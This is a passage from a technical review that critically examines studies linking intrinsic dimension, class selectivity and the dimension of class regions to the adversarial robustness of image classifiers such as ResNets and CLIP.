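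Konz and Mazurowski relate intrinsic dimension to error on new images, and label sharpness to adversarial vulnerability. They attacked each network with a single gradient step that changed each pixel value by 1/255 to 8/255, and measured the increase in loss (the error that training minimises). This increase correlated with label sharpness for every network and attack size, with coefficients from 0.18 to 0.77. The correlation was generally weaker for larger attacks.

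This is moderate evidence at best. If each of the eleven datasets counts as one point, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and only about a third of the 24 coefficients do. Medical scans also differ from photographs in many ways besides label sharpness.

Konz and Mazurowski also derive a lower bound on the average robustness radius. The bound is inversely proportional to label sharpness and doesn't contain the intrinsic dimension. To derive it, they replace the network's Lipschitz constant with the label sharpness, a step they justify only for pairs of images on the data manifold. Attacked images may lie off the manifold. Still, both the bound and the experiment suggest that robustness depends on the separation between classes, which LID doesn't measure. That separation also determined whether 1-NN could be robust.

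### The dimension of a layer's activations

An earlier study looked inside the network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, measured the dimension of the activations in each layer. They did not set this dimension directly. Instead they controlled class selectivity, which for a single unit is

(a − b)/(a + b),

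where a is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and b is its average for all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. By adding a reward or a penalty for selectivity to the training loss, Leavitt and Morcos produced networks that spread class information over many units or kept it in few.

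The experiments used ResNet18 and ResNet50 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10. A layer's dimension was measured as the number of directions needed to account for 95 per cent of the variance in its activations. Networks with low selectivity had higher-dimensional activations in the first nine layers of ResNet18 and throughout ResNet20. These networks were also more vulnerable to single-step and multi-step gradient attacks. A non-linear estimate of dimension gave similar results.

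Networks with higher dimension were therefore more vulnerable to attack but more robust to ordinary image corruption, such as blur. Penalising selectivity raised ResNet18's average accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5 to 17 per cent. Leavitt and Morcos also found that attacks changed the early layers' activations in more directions than ordinary corruption did.

The experiment shows that selectivity affects robustness, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. The outputs of networks with low selectivity were also more sensitive to small changes in the input, and that alone could explain the result. If a network's output changes twice as fast with the input, an attacker needs a perturbation only roughly half as large, whatever the dimension of the activations.

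### The region that a network assigns to a class

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured the dimension of a network's perceptual manifold for each class. They define this manifold as the set of all possible inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9, including images that look like noise to a person.

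To draw a sample from the region, they start with an image of random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They change the image in the direction that raises the log-probability of the class fastest, then reset any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. They repeat these two steps until the probability of the class passes 0.9. For CIFAR-10 they used up to a million samples.

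Their first measure of dimension is the participation ratio. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances of the samples along their principal directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix). The participation ratio is

(Σλ_j)² / Σλ_j².

If the samples vary equally in m directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is m. Unequal variances lower it. With a variance of 9 in one direction and 1 in each of nine others, the ratio is 18²/90, or 3.6, though the samples vary in ten directions.

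The second measure, two-nearest-neighbour dimension, is closer to LID. It uses the ratio of each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest neighbour. If the distances follow a power law with exponent d, this ratio exceeds a value μ with probability μ^(−d). This is Furon's distribution for moving a second neighbour to rank 1. The median ratio is 2^(1/d), or 1.035 for d = 20 and 1.0014 for d = 500. Salvatore and colleagues choose the d that best fits the ratios of all the samples.

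The table compares the networks' regions with photographs of the same kinds of subject.

| Network | Input values | Participation ratio, region | Participation ratio, photographs | Two-neighbour dimension, region | Two-neighbour dimension, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | About 3,060 | About 10 | At least 500 | About 20 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | About 250 | About 10 | At least 150 | About 20 |
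| CLIP, 32-pixel images of cats | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | At least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, 224-pixel images | 150,528 | Over 135,000 | About 20 | At least 3,450 | About 45 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | Over 130,000 | About 20 | Not measured | Not measured |

CLIP compares images with text, so its region consists of images whose features have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with those of a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". Photographs that match a vague phrase score only about 0.3, and white noise scores about 0.25, so ordinary photographs of cats fall outside the region. A meaningless string of letters gave a region of about the same dimension as a real phrase did.

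### Eighteen networks compared

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, drawing on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks. RobustBench reports each network's robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried, which here could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions by both measures, although nobody had trained them to lower this dimension. On ImageNet, where Salvatore and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.8 and used only the participation ratio, robust networks again had lower-dimensional regions.

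However, the decline is uneven. The standard network has a robust accuracy of 0 per cent. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43 per cent, the participation ratio is still 3,016 for frogs but falls to 1,397 for dogs. A network can become far more robust while some of its regions remain almost as high-dimensional as before. In another network, with a robust accuracy of 71 per cent, the ratio is 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer.

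People can recognize the animals in the samples for those three classes, while almost all samples from higher-dimensional regions look like noise. But even the most robust networks' samples vary mainly in different directions from photographs. The two sets of main directions overlap only slightly more than they would by chance.

Salvatore and colleagues also report results by class, but they plot each class's dimension against the network's overall robust accuracy, so the plots do not show whether an attacker can fool a network most easily on its higher-dimensional classes.

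### Why a high-dimensional region might be close to everything

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region of high dimension fills so much of the input space that every image lies close to it. They illustrate this with a solid ellipsoid of dimension d, centred at a random point in a cube with D coordinates. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

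(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes.

The formula has one term for each of two sets of directions. The squared difference between the two random points averages 1/6 in each direction. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no thickness, the full difference remains, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the centre is typically √(d/6) from the point and the ellipsoid extends a distance R towards it, which leaves the second term.

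For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072 and two random points have an expected squared distance of 512. Salvatore and colleagues draw the half-axes at random between 6 and 30, so R is about 19. The expected squared distance to the ellipsoid is about 509 for d = 20, 470 for d = 250 and 179 for d = 2,000. At full dimension, they estimate it at about 50. The formula gives about 11 there because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, but both figures are far below 512.

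The model reproduces the direction of the trend but not the size of real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a Euclidean distance of about 7, whereas an attacker who can change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8/255 can move the image by at most 1.74. Paiton and colleagues found that a move of 0.25 was enough for an attack to succeed on nearly all the images they tested on an undefended network.

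In the model, high dimension brings a region close to other points only if the region is also large. A full-dimensional ball of radius 1 has an expected squared distance of about 468, almost the same as the 250-dimensional ellipsoid with long axes.

In the real networks, the sampling covered a squared distance of about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions, falling towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. These figures are upper bounds on the squared distance to each region, because following the gradient may not lead to the region's nearest point. To check that noise is a fair starting point, the researchers repeated the procedure from photographs, with trucks as the target class. The distances from photographs were slightly shorter than those from noise and correlated strongly with them.

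### What the measured dimension describes

These regions have the full 3,072 dimensions in all 18 networks, because a network's probabilities change continuously with its input. If an image has a probability of 0.95, small enough changes to any of its pixel values keep the probability above 0.9, so the region extends in every direction around the image. The measured values therefore describe the region's shape and the part of it that the sampling reaches.

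The set of all images that a person would call a cat is also 3,072-dimensional, because someone who sees a cat will still see one after a tiny change to any pixel. The values of 10 to 20 come from a collection of photographs and the networks' values come from altered noise, so part of the gap is due to this difference in sampling.

The starting noise has a particularly large effect on the standard network's result. A million images of pure noise, each with 3,072 values, have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite. The standard network's samples have almost the same ratio, about 3,060, because they have moved so little from their starting points that they still have the statistics of noise.

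The participation ratio can also be low when the samples vary in every direction. For example, if 20 directions carry 28 per cent of the variance and the other 3,052 share the rest equally, the ratio is about 245, close to the value for the most robust networks.

The two-neighbour estimates are lower bounds, because in high dimensions even a million samples lie too far apart to show how the region grows at short distances. By a rough calculation, the estimate for pure noise with 3,072 values would be only about 450. Pope and colleagues found a similar limit with another estimator, which gave about 32 for 10,000 generated images whether 64 or all 128 of BigGAN's inputs varied. However, the two-neighbour estimates kept the same ranking of the 18 networks when Salvatore and colleagues increased the number of samples.

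The correlation with robust accuracy could also arise without dimension causing vulnerability. Training that makes a network less sensitive to small changes raises its robust accuracy, and also forces the sampling to change the noise much more before the network becomes confident. If those changes follow patterns that many samples share, the participation ratio falls. Distance and dimension would then both measure the same lower sensitivity, using the same samples.

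The fixed threshold adds to this effect. Robust networks typically give their correct answers on CIFAR-10 test images a probability of only 60 to 70 per cent, whereas standard networks often give 95 per cent or more. A threshold of 0.9 therefore selects ordinary images for a standard network but unusually clear-cut ones for a robust network. Matching the threshold to each network's usual confidence would show how much of the trend remains.

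The correlation can still be informative about networks, but it is limited as evidence about LID. All 18 networks classify the same CIFAR-10 images, so LID in pixel space is the same for every network, and the large differences in robust accuracy must come from the networks and their training.

### Individual inputs

The most direct test of the LID claim would check whether a single network is easier to fool on inputs with higher LID. None of these studies relates an input's own LID to the smallest perturbation that changes the network's label for it. Amsaleg and colleagues compared each query's LID with the smallest move that changed its nearest neighbour, rather than a network's label. Ma and colleagues used LID only to detect attacks, and Paiton and colleagues measured only the distance to the boundary.

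Such a test would have to divide each perturbation by the distance to the input's neighbours, since the theorems concern relative size. If the network's labels followed neighbour ranks, doubling the LID from 20 to 40 should cut the relative perturbation by nearly half, from 0.21 to 0.11 for a move from rank 100 to rank 1. If the decision boundary were equally far from every input, the absolute perturbation would not depend on LID. The test would also need enough neighbours for each estimate. With the 20 neighbours that Ma and colleagues used in each batch, the standard error of an LID estimate is about 22 per cent, which could hide a weak relationship.
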